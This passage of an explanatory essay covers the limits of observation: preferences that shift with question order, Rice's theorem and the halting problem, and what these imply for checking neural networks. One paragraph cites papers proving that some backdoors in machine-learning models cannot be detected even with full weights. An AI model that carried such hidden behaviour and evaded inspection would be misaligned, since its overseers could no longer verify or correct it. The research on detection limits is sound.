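A brain scan would challenge the first step because it provides evidence other than behaviour. Two people who behave identically may reach their decisions in different ways, and a detailed enough scan might show that the lottery player expects to win. Researchers would still need a rule for which brain activity counts as wanting and which as habit or craving. So wants are hidden from anyone who records only behaviour, but whether they are hidden from all observation depends partly on what people mean by a want.

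### Targets that nobody has settled

People's views about their own values can also change depending on how someone asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions affected the answers, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about the rational choice after reading an argument for one side.

Suppose a user has never considered whether an assistant may read private messages to save time. The user would say no if first asked about privacy and yes if first asked about convenience. A brain scan that revealed everything about the user could predict both answers, but it would still not show which one is the target. T(s) has no single value until the user, or somebody else, decides which answer should count.

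The user might choose a procedure, such as "what I would say after hearing both sides". If the procedure always leads to the same answer, it defines a target, which stays hidden only until somebody carries out the procedure or predicts its result. If the answer depends on which side speaks first, the procedure is incomplete, and measuring the user more carefully cannot complete it.

Developers can look for this problem by asking the same question in several forms. Stable answers suggest that the person has a preference to discover. Shifting answers are harder to interpret, since the person may be undecided or may have misunderstood one of the questions. If the person is undecided, training on one form of the question gives the model a definite target set by the developer's choice of wording.

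### Complete observation without a general method

Someone who has a program's code and input has all the relevant information, but may still be unable to work out what the program will do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single method can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether it has the property.

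The proof for one property shows the idea. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print "done".

1. Take any program M. Write a new program that runs M with its output hidden and prints "done" if M finishes.
2. The new program prints "done" exactly when M finishes, so the checker would reveal whether M finishes.
3. Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. If one existed, somebody could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite, running forever if the method predicted that it would finish and finishing if the method predicted that it would run forever.

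Running the program can prove that it prints "done" but not that it never will, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may still print "done" the next day.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A method that lacks one of these properties can still be useful. For example, it might return "unknown" for difficult programs, or accept only programs written in a restricted language. The theorem also doesn't prevent people from proving facts about a particular program, such as that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "done".

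The theorem also does not apply directly to one pass through an ordinary neural network, which takes a fixed number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs. Testing every input is possible in principle but not in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs of 100 tokens. The theorem rules out a fully general check for an agent that can run indefinitely with unlimited memory. If the agent's running time is limited, the theorem no longer rules out such a check, but the check may still take far too long.

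*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) prove that, in some kinds of network, certain hidden behaviours cannot be detected even by someone who has the model's full weights. The proofs rely in part on standard cryptographic assumptions.

### What "in principle" leaves out

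When researchers call something unobservable in principle, they often mean that the evidence does not determine it without further assumptions. This is a fair objection to the strongest readings of these results. Each proof fixes a kind of evidence and allows everything that the evidence does not exclude, whereas doctors, programmers and friends usually know more than that. A single assumption can settle each of the examples:

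| Evidence | Added assumption | Conclusion | How the assumption could turn out false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily totals of two drugs that decay equally, starting at 10 | The patient took 6 units of the first drug | The other 4 units are the second drug | A separate test for either drug gives a different amount |
| A trial with 50% recovery in both groups | The drug harms nobody | The drug affects nobody | Patients with some marker recover less often with the drug |
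| Weekly lottery tickets | The person's errors are random | The person values the tickets | The person reports a mistake about the odds, if the report is reliable |
| A program's code and input | The program stops within 1,000 steps | Running it shows whether it prints "done" | The program is still running after 1,000 steps |

Some of these assumptions are safer than others. A blood test can check the first directly. The trial can reveal harm only if it happens to record the right marker, and adding more patients of the same kind would only make the estimates of the two equal recovery rates more precise. A doctor who assumes that the drug harms nobody would therefore become more confident that it does nothing, even if it prevented half of the patients from recovering. For the lottery player, checking the assumption about errors requires another assumption about which reports to trust.

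The assumption about the program is different because developers can make it true by stopping every program after 1,000 steps and treating any that has not finished as a failure. They have no similar rule that would make a harmful drug safe or a person's consistent mistakes random.
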